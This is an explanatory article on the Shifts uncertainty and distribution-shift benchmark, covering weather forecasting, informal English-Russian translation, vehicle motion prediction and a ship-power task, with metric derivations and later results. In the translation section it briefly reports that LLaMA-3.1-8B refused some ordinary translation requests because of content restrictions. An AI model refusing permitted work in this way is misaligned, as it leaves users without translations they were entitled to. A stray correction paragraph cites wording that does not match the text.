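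*Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to improve generalisation, still uses the dataset to test robustness. It lists 127 features, which suggests that the inputs include the four metadata columns. A model given the date and location has a different task from the baseline's, so readers should check which inputs were used before comparing results.

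### How much of the gap is distribution shift?

The partition changes season and climate together, which Kolesnikov calls a hybrid shift. The canonical results alone therefore cannot show which of the two makes predictions worse, or whether the shifted rows are harder for any model to predict.

To address this, Malinin and colleagues retrained the CatBoost models with extra rows from the snow and polar climates, from the later months, or from both, and tested them again on the shifted evaluation data.

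| Training data | RMSE (°C) | Precipitation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 2.37 | 46.7% |
| With the missing climates | 2.26 | 50.4% |
| With the missing months | 2.16 | 50.2% |
| With both | 2.04 | 53.0% |

For temperature, the missing months mattered about twice as much as the missing climates. For precipitation, the two mattered equally.

The last row is the most important. Malinin and colleagues label this setting "no shift", yet the RMSE is 2.04°C, far above the 1.52°C on in-domain data. The canonical ensemble's error rose by 0.85°C under shift, and training on more varied data removed only 0.33°C of that increase. Some of the remainder may still be due to shift, because the extra rows seem to cover snow climates in winter and warm climates in summer but not snow climates in summer. But much of the gap between in-domain and shifted scores probably reflects weather that is harder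 to predict, or stations where the physical forecasts are worse. Measuring the effect of the shift itself requires comparing two models on the same test rows, one trained on matching data and one not.

That experiment covers only the accuracy of the predictions. It remains an open question how the uncertainty scores behave when only the season or only the climate changes. Researchers could test this by repartitioning the full dataset.

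The data cover a single year, so no repartitioning can separate the effect of summer from whatever else was particular to the summer of 2019, including any changes that the forecasting centres made to their models. The shifted evaluation rows cover only eight weeks, during which neighbouring stations recorded much the same weather, so the half a million rows provide far fewer independent tests. The published spread in RMSE for single models, at most 0.03°C, comes from different random seeds and does not measure how much the result would change in another year.

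The scenario is also harsher than what most forecasting services face. A service that has run for several years has records of earlier summers and of every climate where it operates. Its models are affected by slower changes from one year to the next, which a twelve-month dataset does not contain.

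## Translating informal English into Russian

The second Shifts task is translating informal English into Russian. Translation services are trained mostly on edited text, but their users also type slang, profanity, emojis and misspelt words. Two good translators would word the same sentence differently, so error and uncertainty are harder to define for a translation than for a single number such as a temperature forecast.

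### Training on news, testing on Reddit

Malinin and colleagues took their training data from WMT'20, the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly comparisons of translation systems. The training text is mainly news and parliamentary records, while the shifted data consists of comments from the discussion site Reddit.

| Part | Source | Sentence pairs | Average English length (words) |
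|---|---|---|---|
| Training | WMT'20 corpus | 62 million | 23.9 |
| Development, in-domain | News, from WMT'19 | 1,997 | 24.5 |
| Development, shifted | Reddit, from WMT'19 | 1,362 | 17.2 |
| Evaluation, in-domain | News, from GlobalVoices | 3,000 | 25.1 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Reddit, newly collected | 3,063 | 16.1 |

To build the shifted evaluation set, the team collected 100,000 Reddit comments, split them into sentences and drew 3,500 sentences at random. They removed one-word phrases and sentences without letters, which left a little over 3,000. Professional editors then corrected the grammar, spelling and punctuation but were told to keep the informal style, and Yandex's translators put the corrected sentences into Russian. A model receives the original sentence, mistakes included, but its output is scored against the translation of the corrected one, so a system that imitated the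 writer's misspellings in Russian would lose points.

Yandex staff also marked the Reddit sentences with seven flags, several of which can apply to one sentence:

- **Punctuation:** missing or wrong marks, or formatting code.
- **Spelling:** misspelt words, wrongly joined words or misused hyphens.
- **Capitalization:** capitals missing or in the wrong place.
- **Fluency:** wrong or missing prepositions and pronouns, or ungrammatical forms.
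- **Slang:** slang words and abbreviations, such as "cuz" for "because".
- **Emoji:** emojis at the end of the sentence or in place of words.
- **Tags:** markup for usernames or code.

The flags let researchers analyze which irregularities go with the largest errors. Profanity has no flag of its own, although it is one of the features that set the Reddit data apart.

### Scoring a translation by its overlap with a reference

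BLEU, for decades the usual score for machine translation, counts how many short word sequences of the output also occur in a human reference translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that match, where a repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Let $c$ and $r$ be the total lengths of the outputs and the references. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

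The middle factor penalises outputs that are too short. BLEU works on a whole test set but works poorly on single sentences, because a sentence with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. Retention curves need an error for every sentence, so Malinin and colleagues use GLEU, a relative of BLEU that is stable for single sentences. The version of GLEU that Google introduced pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall.

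Suppose the reference is "he will not come today" and the output is "he will not arrive today". The output is a good translation, but its GLEU is only 50, because each sentence has 14 sequences of one to four words and 7 of them match. BLEU for this sentence alone would be zero.

A translation system usually produces several candidate translations, or hypotheses, each with a confidence weight $w_h$, and the weights sum to one. **Expected GLEU** (eGLEU) is the weighted average over the hypotheses, and **maximum GLEU** (maxGLEU) takes the best one:

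$$\text{eGLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h} w_{i,h}\,\text{GLEU}_{i,h}, \qquad \text{maxGLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_h\,\text{GLEU}_{i,h}.$$

If three hypotheses have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and GLEU scores of 40, 20 and 60, the expected GLEU (eGLEU) is 40 and the maximum (maxGLEU) is 60. Picking the best hypothesis requires seeing the reference, so maxGLEU is an upper bound. The error in the retention curves is 100 minus eGLEU.

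### Uncertainty about a whole sentence

The baseline models are Transformers, neural networks that write the translation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a sentence $y$ given the source $x$ is the product of the token probabilities,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},\,x).$$

For a classifier with nine precipitation classes, the entropy is a sum of nine terms. A translation model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about $10^{89}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to sum over, so any practical uncertainty score uses a small sample of them.

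A low probability for a single translation can also mean either that the model can't translate the source sentence reliably or only that the sentence has many good translations. If there are ten equally good translations, a perfect model might give each of them 10%.

With an ensemble, one must also choose whether to average the members' probabilities for whole sentences or for each token. Suppose one member gives the tokens of a two-token translation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each member assigns the whole sentence a probability of 0.09, so averaging the sentence probabilities gives 0.09. Averaging token by token gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues called uncertainty for such structured outputs an unsolved problem, because every measure requires assumptions about how the tokens depend on each other.

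Their baseline takes a simple route. It uses beam search, which extends the most promising partial translations in parallel, and keeps the five best. The uncertainty score is the negative log-likelihood averaged over these five:

$$U(x) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{h=1}^{5} \ln P(y_h \mid x).$$

For a single model this measures data uncertainty. For the ensemble of three models it measures total uncertainty.

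Each additional token lowers the product of token probabilities, so the score depends on sentence length. The usual remedy is to divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Without that division, Reddit sentences would tend to look more certain than the news sentences because they are about a third shorter, when they should look less certain for shift detection to work.

### The shift shows up, but R-AUC hardly moves

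On the evaluation data, the baseline's translations scored as follows.

| | News | Reddit | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single model | 29.5 | 21.0 | 26.4 |
| BLEU, ensemble of three | 30.1 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Expected GLEU, ensemble | 30.9 | 23.6 | 27.2 |
| Maximum GLEU, ensemble | 36.8 | 29.9 | 33.3 |

The ensemble loses 8.5 BLEU points on Reddit, while ensembling gains only about half a point. The gap between expected and maximum GLEU is about 6 points, so Malinin and colleagues conclude that ranking the five hypotheses better would help considerably. Some of that gap, though, comes from hypotheses that match the reference's wording by chance.

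The two halves also differ in topic, sentence length and how their reference translations were made, so the 8.5 points don't isolate the effect of informal language. For the weather task, the team ran an experiment that added matching training data, but there is no similar experiment for translation.

The uncertainty scores give a mixed picture:

| | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Shift detection (ROC-AUC) | 79.2% | 80.1% |
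| R-AUC (lower is better) | 34.80 | 34.57 |
| F1-AUC | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| F1 at 95% retention | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Shift detection of 80.1% is respectable, but an R-AUC of 34.57 is only 5% below the 36.40 that a random ranking of the same translations would get (half the mean error of 72.80). The ensemble's gain over the single model comes almost entirely from its lower mean error rather than better uncertainty estimates, since the lower error alone would account for 0.22 of the 0.23 reduction in R-AUC.

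R-AUC follows accuracy when errors are of similar size. The ensemble's mean error is 69.1 on news and 76.4 on Reddit, so giving an expert a Reddit sentence removes only slightly more error than giving them a news sentence. An uncertainty score that separated news from Reddit perfectly but ranked sentences randomly within each would reduce R-AUC only to about 35.5. The baseline does better, at 34.57, so its score must also carry some information about errors within the two sources.

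The overlap measure itself keeps the errors high and close together. The example with "come" and "arrive" shows that a perfect translation can have an error of 50. A model's uncertainty can't predict which synonym the human translator chose.

F1-AUC is more informative here because it treats each translation as either acceptable or not. An F1 of 0.36 at 95% retention implies that a little over a fifth of the ensemble's translations counted as acceptable, provided the ranking is no worse than random. With that share, a random ranking would have an F1-AUC of about 0.27 and a perfect one about 0.58. The ensemble's 0.38 is roughly a third of the way from random to perfect, so it has a modest ability to pick out the acceptable translations.

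As with the weather data, the more harmful shift was harder to detect. On the development data, the ensemble lost 11.7 BLEU points on Reddit, but shift detection reached only 69.3%. The published translation results cover only total uncertainty, which was the weaker kind of score for detecting shift in the weather data, so this ensemble may be able to do better than 80.1%.

No entry in the 2021 competition beat the baseline, and the translation track had no winner. Yandex Research gives no further reason.

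### How current systems handle informal text

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, many of them large language models or built on them. Professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. For English into Russian, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 83.4, while the human reference translations scored 70.5. Overlap with the reference is no longer a sensible measure of quality when a system translates better than the reference.

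The top Russian scores were 83.7 on social media posts and 83.6 on news, so the gap that dominated the Shifts results had disappeared, at least for the best system. I would not give much weight to the 0.1-point difference, because the English social data came from only nine discussion threads on Mastodon, a social network, and the six Russian annotators agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.36). The organisers had also deliberately chosen difficult news, mostly opinion pieces, which may be part of the reason the gap closed.

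*Correction: the sentence beginning "I would not read too much" should read "The near-tie is weak evidence: the English social data came from only nine discussion threads on Mastodon, a social network, and the six Russian annotators agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.36)." Two earlier clauses should be in the active voice: "the metrics compare its output with a translation of the corrected one" and "translators produced the two sets of references in different ways".*

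The same evaluation included RoCS-MT, a set of Reddit texts full of misspellings, dropped vowels and improvised acronyms, which is much closer to the Shifts data. On these texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 13th for Russian. Wenyiil, third in the human ranking, fell to 30th, and Laniqo rose from 16th to third. These ranks come from COMET-Kiwi, an automatic metric that sometimes gave higher scores to systems that copied a stretched word such as "mooooorreeee" instead of translating it, so they can't establish which leading systems struggle most. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that leading systems still struggle with non-standard input.

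*Redefining Machine Translation on Social Network Services with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that language models are less effective on informal posts than on formal text. Its benchmark has 2,858 English–Chinese cases, which are often difficult for cultural reasons. For instance, a good Chinese translation of "You are not my type" literally says that someone is "not my dish".

Language models can also fail in ways that the 2021 baseline could not. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, refused some translation requests because of its built-in content restrictions. These refusals depend on what the text is about and don't indicate how likely an error is, even though they look like abstention.

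Researchers also disagree on how to translate informal text correctly. The Shifts editors removed the writers' mistakes before translation. The plans for this year's WMT comparison (WMT, 2026) instead include cases where the user asks the system to reproduce slang, stretched words and expressive punctuation such as "WHAT?!?!". A translation that is right under one rule can lose points under the other, so scores from the two tests are not comparable.

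### Learned quality estimates outside the news domain

COMET-Kiwi is a quality estimation model, separate from the translation system. It predicts how a human would rate a translation from the source and the translation alone, without a reference translation. A service can use the prediction like an uncertainty score and send the worst-rated translations to a person. But quality estimation models are trained on human ratings of particular kinds of text, so distribution shift can make their predictions less accurate too.

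In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics comparison called metrics trained on human ratings "not only better, but also robust to different domains". *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) tested this claim on biomedical text. The trained metrics' agreement with human ratings dropped substantially relative to that of simple overlap measures and pretrained metrics not trained on ratings.

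The 2025 results give more reason for caution. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a larger version of COMET-Kiwi scored Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called RuZh almost equally for Russian, at 0.634 and 0.633. Human annotators later gave them 83.4 and 57.9. These averages cover all domains, including news, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the discrepancy.

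Optimisation against the metrics is another cause. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by automatic scores in all but one language pair but did less well with human annotators, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest this happened because its developers used automatic metrics as a training signal. The gap was most extreme for Egyptian Arabic, where the system ranked first by automatic scores but received 3.2 out of 100 from humans. Systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that quality estimation would probably miss because its input usually doesn't specify the language variety.

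Scores for individual translations are even less certain. Kocmi and colleagues ranked translated paragraphs by each of five automatic metrics and split each ranking into ten equal groups, from worst to best. For 24% of the paragraphs, at least two of the metrics differed by six or more groups. A service that withheld the lowest-scoring translations would therefore withhold quite different ones depending on which metric it used.

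One response is to adapt the estimator to each domain. *LocQE* (2026) does so for localisation, the adaptation of products to local markets, using human editors' corrections to machine output. WMT planned to have humans evaluate every system in its 2026 comparison and to stop using automatic scores to decide which systems to drop.

These results are for estimates made by a separate model. The WMT comparisons score translations, not the translating model's own confidence, so they don't show whether a current language model's likelihoods would predict errors on Reddit text at least as well as the 2021 baseline's did.

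### Is Reddit still a shift?

The Shifts translation data, including the Russian references, were meant to become fully public when the competition ended in November 2021. Any model trained on web data since then may have been trained on them. No case of this is documented, but nobody can rule it out for a model with undisclosed training data. The news half could also have entered training data from GlobalVoices, which had already published the articles in both languages.

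The Reddit half counts as shifted because the WMT'20 corpus consists mainly of formal text. A language model trained on a large part of the web, however, has probably been trained on a great deal of informal English, including Reddit. For such a model, the Reddit sentences may be as close to the training data as news is, even if it was not trained on those exact sentences. Shift detection near 50% would then not indicate a flaw in the model. The benchmark keeps its original meaning only for models trained solely on the WMT'20 corpus.

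Kocmi and colleagues reduce the overlap with training data by collecting recent texts, using news from February 2025 and posts from March and April. This protects comparisons only temporarily, because they publish the test data afterwards and later models can train on it.

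## Predicting vehicle motion in new cities

A self-driving car must predict where nearby vehicles will be in a few seconds so that it has time to slow down or steer smoothly. The third Shifts task tests such predictions in cities and weather that are missing from the training data. As in translation, several answers may be reasonable. A car waiting at a T-junction can turn left or right, so a good model predicts both paths and gives each a probability.

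### Training in Moscow, testing in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

Yandex's self-driving fleet recorded the 600,000 scenes in Russia (Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis), Israel (Modiin and Tel Aviv) and the United States (Ann Arbor). Each scene lasts ten seconds. A model receives the first five seconds and predicts the last five, as 25 positions at intervals of 0.2 seconds. Its inputs are a detailed map showing lanes, crossings and traffic lights, and the position and velocity of every vehicle and pedestrian that the car's sensors tracked.

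| Part | Places | Precipitation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | None | 388,406 |
| Development, in-domain | Moscow | None | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis | None, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Evaluation, in-domain | Moscow | None | 26,865 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | None, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

Two thirds of the shifted evaluation scenes come from Ann Arbor. The training scenes contain 5.6 million vehicle paths to predict, or about 15 per scene.

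Yandex oversampled scenes in which its own motion predictor had made mistakes, so errors on these data are probably higher than in ordinary driving, even in Moscow. It also removed scenes with a detected failure of the car's onboard systems, so the benchmark can't show how well a predictor performs when snow blocks a sensor.

### Scoring a set of possible paths

The **average displacement error** (ADE) of a path is its mean distance from the true path over the 25 steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. A model in this task may give up to five paths, with confidences $c_d$ that sum to one. Malinin and colleagues combine their errors in two ways:

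$$\text{minADE} = \min_d \text{ADE}_d, \qquad \text{weightedADE} = \sum_d c_d\,\text{ADE}_d.$$

The minimum ignores the confidences, so a model gets full credit for a correct path to which it gave a 1% chance. The weighted version has a worse fault, which is that it can reward a path nobody would drive. Suppose a car will end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, with equal probability. A model that predicts both has one path right and the other 20 metres off, for a weighted error of 10 metres. A model that predicts straight ahead, into the wall opposite, is also 10 metres off in either case. If the true end position varies by about a metre around each point, the wall wins, at 10.0 metres against 10.4. (The example in the Shifts paper shows a much larger gap, but its numbers are those of squared distances.)

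The **corrected negative log-likelihood** (cNLL) avoids this. It treats each predicted path as the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction, and subtracts a constant so that a perfect prediction scores zero. For one vehicle, with $s_t^{d}$ the position on path $d$ at step $t$ and $s_t^*$ the true one, it simplifies to

$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln \sum_d c_d \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{25} \lVert s_t^{d} - s_t^* \rVert^2\Big).$$

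In the T-junction example, the model with two paths now scores about 1 and the model that predicts straight ahead about 51.

Because the formula adds up squared distances, a few large errors can dominate the average. A predicted path that drifts away steadily and ends 10 metres from the true position scores 442. If one vehicle in eight has such an error and the other seven predictions are perfect, the mean is about 55. Confidence matters far less, since a perfect path with a confidence of only 1% scores 4.6. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) call the fixed spread of one metre unsuitable for probabilistic prediction. A model with high uncertainty about how far a car will travel can't improve its score by predicting a wider spread.

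### Two baselines that imitate recorded driving

Both baselines are networks that learn to imitate the recorded paths. **Behavioural cloning** uses a recurrent network, which predicts each position from the scene and the positions before it. The **deep imitative model** uses an autoregressive flow, which transforms random noise into a path one step at a time. Malinin and colleagues combined networks of each kind with a method called Robust Imitative Planning. For an ensemble of five, it works as follows:

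1. Each network generates ten paths for the vehicle, which makes 50.
2. All five networks compute the log-likelihood of all 50 paths.
3. Average the five values for each path and keep the five paths with the highest averages.
4. Rescale these averages into confidences that sum to one.
5. Take the mean of the five averages and reverse its sign. The result is the uncertainty score.

The confidences show how likely each path is relative to the others, while the uncertainty score applies to the whole prediction for that vehicle in that scene. The score is high when the networks assign low likelihood even to their own best paths.

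The ensembles of five had the following errors on the evaluation data. Displacement errors are in metres.

| | Moscow | New cities | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, minADE | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| Cloning, weightedADE | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Cloning, cNLL | 57.8 | 95.0 | 65.2 |
| Imitative, minADE | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Imitative, weightedADE | 1.42 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Imitative, cNLL | 51.2 | 78.9 | 56.7 |

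The cloning ensemble's cNLL rises by 65% in the new cities, but its displacement errors rise by only 26% to 30%. Most of that difference arises because cNLL uses squared distances, and a 28% increase in every distance would raise a squared score by about 64%.

Which baseline is more accurate depends on the score. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the imitative model produces more varied paths, so one of its paths is more often close to the true one, which improves its minADE and cNLL. They suggest that in simple scenes it also adds needlessly complicated paths, which worsens its weightedADE.

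Ensembling improved accuracy much less here than it did for the weather forecasts. Going from one network to five lowered the cNLL of behavioural cloning from 67.9 to 65.2 but raised that of the imitative model from 55.6 to 56.7.

### The less accurate ensemble ranks its errors better

The cloning ensemble has the worse cNLL over the full evaluation set but the better R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve. The third column gives half the mean error, which is the R-AUC of a random ranking.

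| Ensemble of five | cNLL | Random ranking | R-AUC | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 65.20 | 32.60 | 10.57 | 32% |
| Imitative | 56.73 | 28.37 | 15.16 | 53% |

Malinin and colleagues conclude that the cloning ensemble's uncertainty is more informative. Its curve is higher than the imitative ensemble's when all predictions are kept, but the area under it is smaller, so the two curves must cross. The imitative ensemble is therefore better, at least by cNLL, for a car that always has to act on its own predictions, but the cloning ensemble is better if the car can get help with enough of the difficult cases.

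The size of cloning's advantage depends on the error measure. With cNLL, an uncertainty score that flags a few enormous misses removes most of the area under the retention curve, so the gap may partly reflect how concentrated each ensemble's misses are. With weightedADE, cloning still ranks its errors better, but by much less, with an R-AUC of 48% of the random value compared with 55% for the imitative model.

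Combining three cloning networks that also used Monte Carlo dropout, a source of variety that takes less compute, worked better than the deep ensemble. The combination had an R-AUC of 9.39, the lowest among the baselines.

### Near-chance shift detection and the decision to hand over control

The same uncertainty scores barely distinguish the new cities from Moscow. Single networks and ensembles of five detect the shift with a ROC-AUC between 51% and 53%, where 50% is chance. On the development data, the cloning ensemble had a ROC-AUC of 49%.

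Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may be large in every scene. If so, it could hide any extra uncertainty due to an unfamiliar city. The weather results provide some support for this, because scores of total uncertainty were much worse at detecting shift than scores of ensemble disagreement. The motion baselines include no score of disagreement alone. One variant subtracts the spread among the networks from their average, but it reached only 51.4% for the cloning ensemble.

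Another likely reason is that many vehicles behave the same way in every city. The evaluation data have about 434,000 tags for stationary vehicles, compared with 414,000 for vehicles moving forward. A parked car is as easy to predict in Tel Aviv as in Moscow, so a model's uncertainty about it should be equally low in both.

A planner needs to identify which predictions are likely to be wrong, and the uncertainty scores remain useful for that in new cities. The cloning ensemble's R-AUC is 32% of the random value in Moscow and 35% in the new cities. Failing to recognise a new city is not in itself a serious problem, because the car can determine its location and detect rain without the scores.

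An uncertainty threshold set in one city can be dangerous in another. Suppose an engineer sets it on Moscow data so that the car requests help with the most uncertain 5% of vehicles. The uncertainty scores have nearly the same distribution in the new cities, so the car would probably request help with about 5% there too, although the mean cNLL is 65% higher. The scores still rank vehicles within a city by risk, but they don't reflect the higher overall risk in the new cities. An operator entering a new city would have to reset the threshold using local recordings.

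Even with a good threshold, the retention curve overstates how well handing over control would work. It replaces each rejected prediction with the true path, but a remote operator can't know which way another driver will turn. It also measures the share of vehicles rejected, whereas a car hands over control of a whole scene. With about 15 vehicles in a scene, a threshold that flags 5% of vehicles would flag at least one in more than half of all scenes if the flags were independent. The real handover rate should be lower, because flags will cluster in busy scenes and many flagged vehicles will be out of the car's way, but it could still be far above 5%.

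### What the competition entries improved

SBTeam won the 2021 competition. According to Wiederer and colleagues, it drew each scene as a top-down image and processed it with a vision transformer. To estimate uncertainty, it used error regression, training a network to predict how large the error would be.

*Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the second-place entry, which uses graph neural networks to represent lanes and vehicles as connected points. A separate network estimates the uncertainty, and the model runs only once per prediction, so it needs less computation than an ensemble. The third-place entry, described in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021), added a self-attention layer. Yandex Research also gave an honourable mention to Thomas Gilles and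 colleagues, who predict a heatmap of likely positions and compute the uncertainty as an integral over it.

The table compares the entries with the cloning ensemble and with the model that Wiederer and colleagues published two years later.

| | cNLL | R-AUC | Share of random | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning ensemble | 65.2 | 10.57 | 32% | 52.1% |
| Third place | not reported | 8.64 | not reported | not reported |
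| Second place | 15.6 | 2.62 | 34% | 54.0% |
| First place | 15.7 | 2.57 | 33% | 53.1% |
| 2023 model | 12.0 | 2.21 | 37% | 59.3% |

The winner, SBTeam, had an R-AUC 76% below that of the baseline, a cloning ensemble, and its mean error was also 76% lower. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from better predictions. Relative to a random ranking, SBTeam's uncertainty estimates were no better than the baseline's.

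The two leading teams also trained their models on nearly the same quantity that the competition scored. Both models output a mixture of paths with a fixed spread, so their training loss equals the cNLL up to a constant. The winner, SBTeam, did much worse than the baseline cloning ensemble on weightedADE, at 1.85 metres against 1.08. Its R-AUC computed from weightedADE was also worse, at 0.455 against 0.258, so it would have lost to the baseline under that score.

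The 2023 model is more accurate and more robust. Its cNLL rises by 31% in the new cities, from 11.3 to 14.7, compared with 65% for the cloning ensemble. It predicts motion in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor far better than the 2021 baselines did in Moscow.

### Separate scores for errors and for unfamiliar scenes

Wiederer and colleagues use an error-regression network to find bad predictions and a Gaussian mixture to detect shift, rather than one score for both. The mixture describes how the network's internal features are distributed over the training scenes, and a new scene counts as unfamiliar if its features fall where the training data are sparse. The next table shows results from a version of the model that also estimates the spread of its predictions, with R-AUC computed from weightedADE.

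| Score | R-AUC | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.536 | 50% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.440 | 56.8% |
| Error regression | 0.232 | 52.3% |
| Perfect ranking | 0.190 | not applicable |

Error regression closes 88% of the gap between a random and a perfect ranking, but it barely detects distribution shift. Some of that 88% is easy to achieve because the error is partly known in advance. When a model predicts two paths that lie far apart, its weightedADE will be large whichever one the vehicle takes. The two additional modules increase the running time by only about 5%.

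*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) further improved shift detection, reaching 71.0% on the Shifts data. The method splits the five seconds of history in half and trains an additional network to predict the second half from the first. The car has already observed the second half, so it can compute the loss immediately. The uncertainty score is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs of the network's last layer, which roughly measures how much the network's internal representation would have to change to fit what happened. The loss itself detects shift barely better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 51%.

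A ROC-AUC of 71% is still too low to detect shifted cases reliably. If the scores for shifted and in-domain cases were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the shifted cases would also flag about 22% of the in-domain ones. De Vita and colleagues also don't report whether the gradient score identifies bad predictions.

De Vita and colleagues also ran tests on Argoverse, another driving dataset. They removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and then tried to detect the missing kind of motion, with a ROC-AUC between 70% and 79%. But the unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what happened on the Shifts data, so a car that treats large gradients as a warning would flag the wrong vehicles. They think this happened because removing so much data made training unstable.

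In a driving simulator, the same method separated safe episodes from those that ended in a collision one second later, with a ROC-AUC of at least 95.8% on all three tasks. One second may be enough for the car to start braking, but it gives a remote operator very little time to take over.

### ControlledShifts: one dataset, three kinds of shift

Moving from Moscow to Ann Arbor changes many things at once. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, instead keep one dataset and change how they divide it. They use about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One function describes each scenario by a chosen property, and a second withholds scenarios at an extreme of that property for testing. The withheld scenarios are "unseen", and the rest, used for training and validation, are "seen". Three versions of the benchmark use different properties:

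- **BackgroundAgents** counts the road users that, according to human annotators, don't affect the self-driving car's behaviour. The test set is the 15% of scenarios with the most of them, after Navarro and colleagues have deleted them from the scene. Ideally, the deletion leaves the predictions unchanged.
- **EgoSafeShift** rates how much danger the car has to anticipate and withholds the 15% of scenarios with the highest ratings.
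- **Environments** compares the structure of the road maps and withholds the most distinct groups, which are mostly long, straight roads.

The benchmark summarises five error measures in two scores. For error measure $m$, each model is compared with a reference through the ratio $\rho = m_{\text{reference}}/m_{\text{model}}$, which is above 1 if the model does better. The score is the average over the measures of

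$$\sqrt{\rho_{\text{seen}} \cdot \rho_{\text{unseen}}}.$$

**Quality** compares a model with a naive network that receives neither the map nor the other road users. **Stability** compares it with the same model trained and tested on a random split. The results below are the published scores averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
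| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive network | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. The naive network is the most stable because its accuracy is already low, so a small drop in accuracy under shift is poor evidence that a model is good.

Averaged over the five models, the final displacement error of the best path changed by less than 1% under the random split. It rose by 21% on BackgroundAgents, 11% on EgoSafeShift and 13% on Environments. EgoSafeShift had the smallest of these three increases, but it was the only version in which predicted paths came too close to other road users more often (by 26%), so displacement error alone understates this shift's effect on safety.

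Combining such different measures can also hide a failure. MTR has a stability of 0.99 on BackgroundAgents, although its final displacement error is 21% higher on the unseen scenarios than on the seen ones. Its collision rate is 39% lower on the unseen scenarios, perhaps partly because fewer road users remain to collide with. Without the collision rate, its stability would be 0.93.

Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per version and attribute all differences to the shift, but their results cast doubt on this. The naive network's final displacement error is about 10.6 metres on both parts of the random split, compared with 8.0 and 7.7 metres on the two parts of Environments. Both versions divide the same scenarios, and rearranging them can't by itself lower the error on both parts, so the network trained for Environments must have turned out better. The other models' quality is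 scored relative to this network, so their lower scores on Environments may have little to do with road layouts. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how large this effect is.

ControlledShifts builds on several narrower tests. CausalAgents, which Navarro and colleagues adapted for BackgroundAgents, measures how predictions change when irrelevant road users are removed. SafeShift, the source of EgoSafeShift, withholds risky scenarios. CarNovel tests unfamiliar road layouts, and LongComp tests new combinations of the car's own situation and the traffic around it. Results from these tests are hard to compare because each uses a different kind of shift. ControlledShifts makes comparison easier, but it does not yet cover a change of city or weather, the two shifts in the Yandex data.

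The benchmark tests robustness but barely tests uncertainty. Only one of its five measures uses the model's stated confidences. That measure adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final displacement error of the best path, where $p$ is the model's confidence in that path. For AutoBot, the added amount is 0.69 on every version, seen and unseen, which is the value for a model that gives each of its six paths a probability of one sixth. AutoBot's confidences therefore appear not to indicate which path is likelier, yet it ranks second in quality.

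## Estimating a cargo ship's power consumption

The first three Shifts tasks came from Yandex's services. In 2022, *Shifts 2.0* added two from other fields: finding lesions in brain scans, and estimating how much power a cargo ship's main engine delivers to the propeller shaft. DeepSea, a shipping-software firm in Athens, built the ship task from the records of a bulk carrier in service. It also made a second version of the data in which a physics model calculates the power, so the correct answer and the amount of noise are known.

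Shaft power largely determines how much fuel a ship burns. Operators use estimates of it to budget fuel and to choose speeds and routes. In *On the Evaluation of Uncertainty of AI models for Ship Powering*, Tsompopoulou, Athanassopoulos and colleagues (2022) warn that a model that is fairly accurate on average can still be badly wrong in some conditions, which can ruin decisions such as weather routing.

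### How a power error wastes fuel

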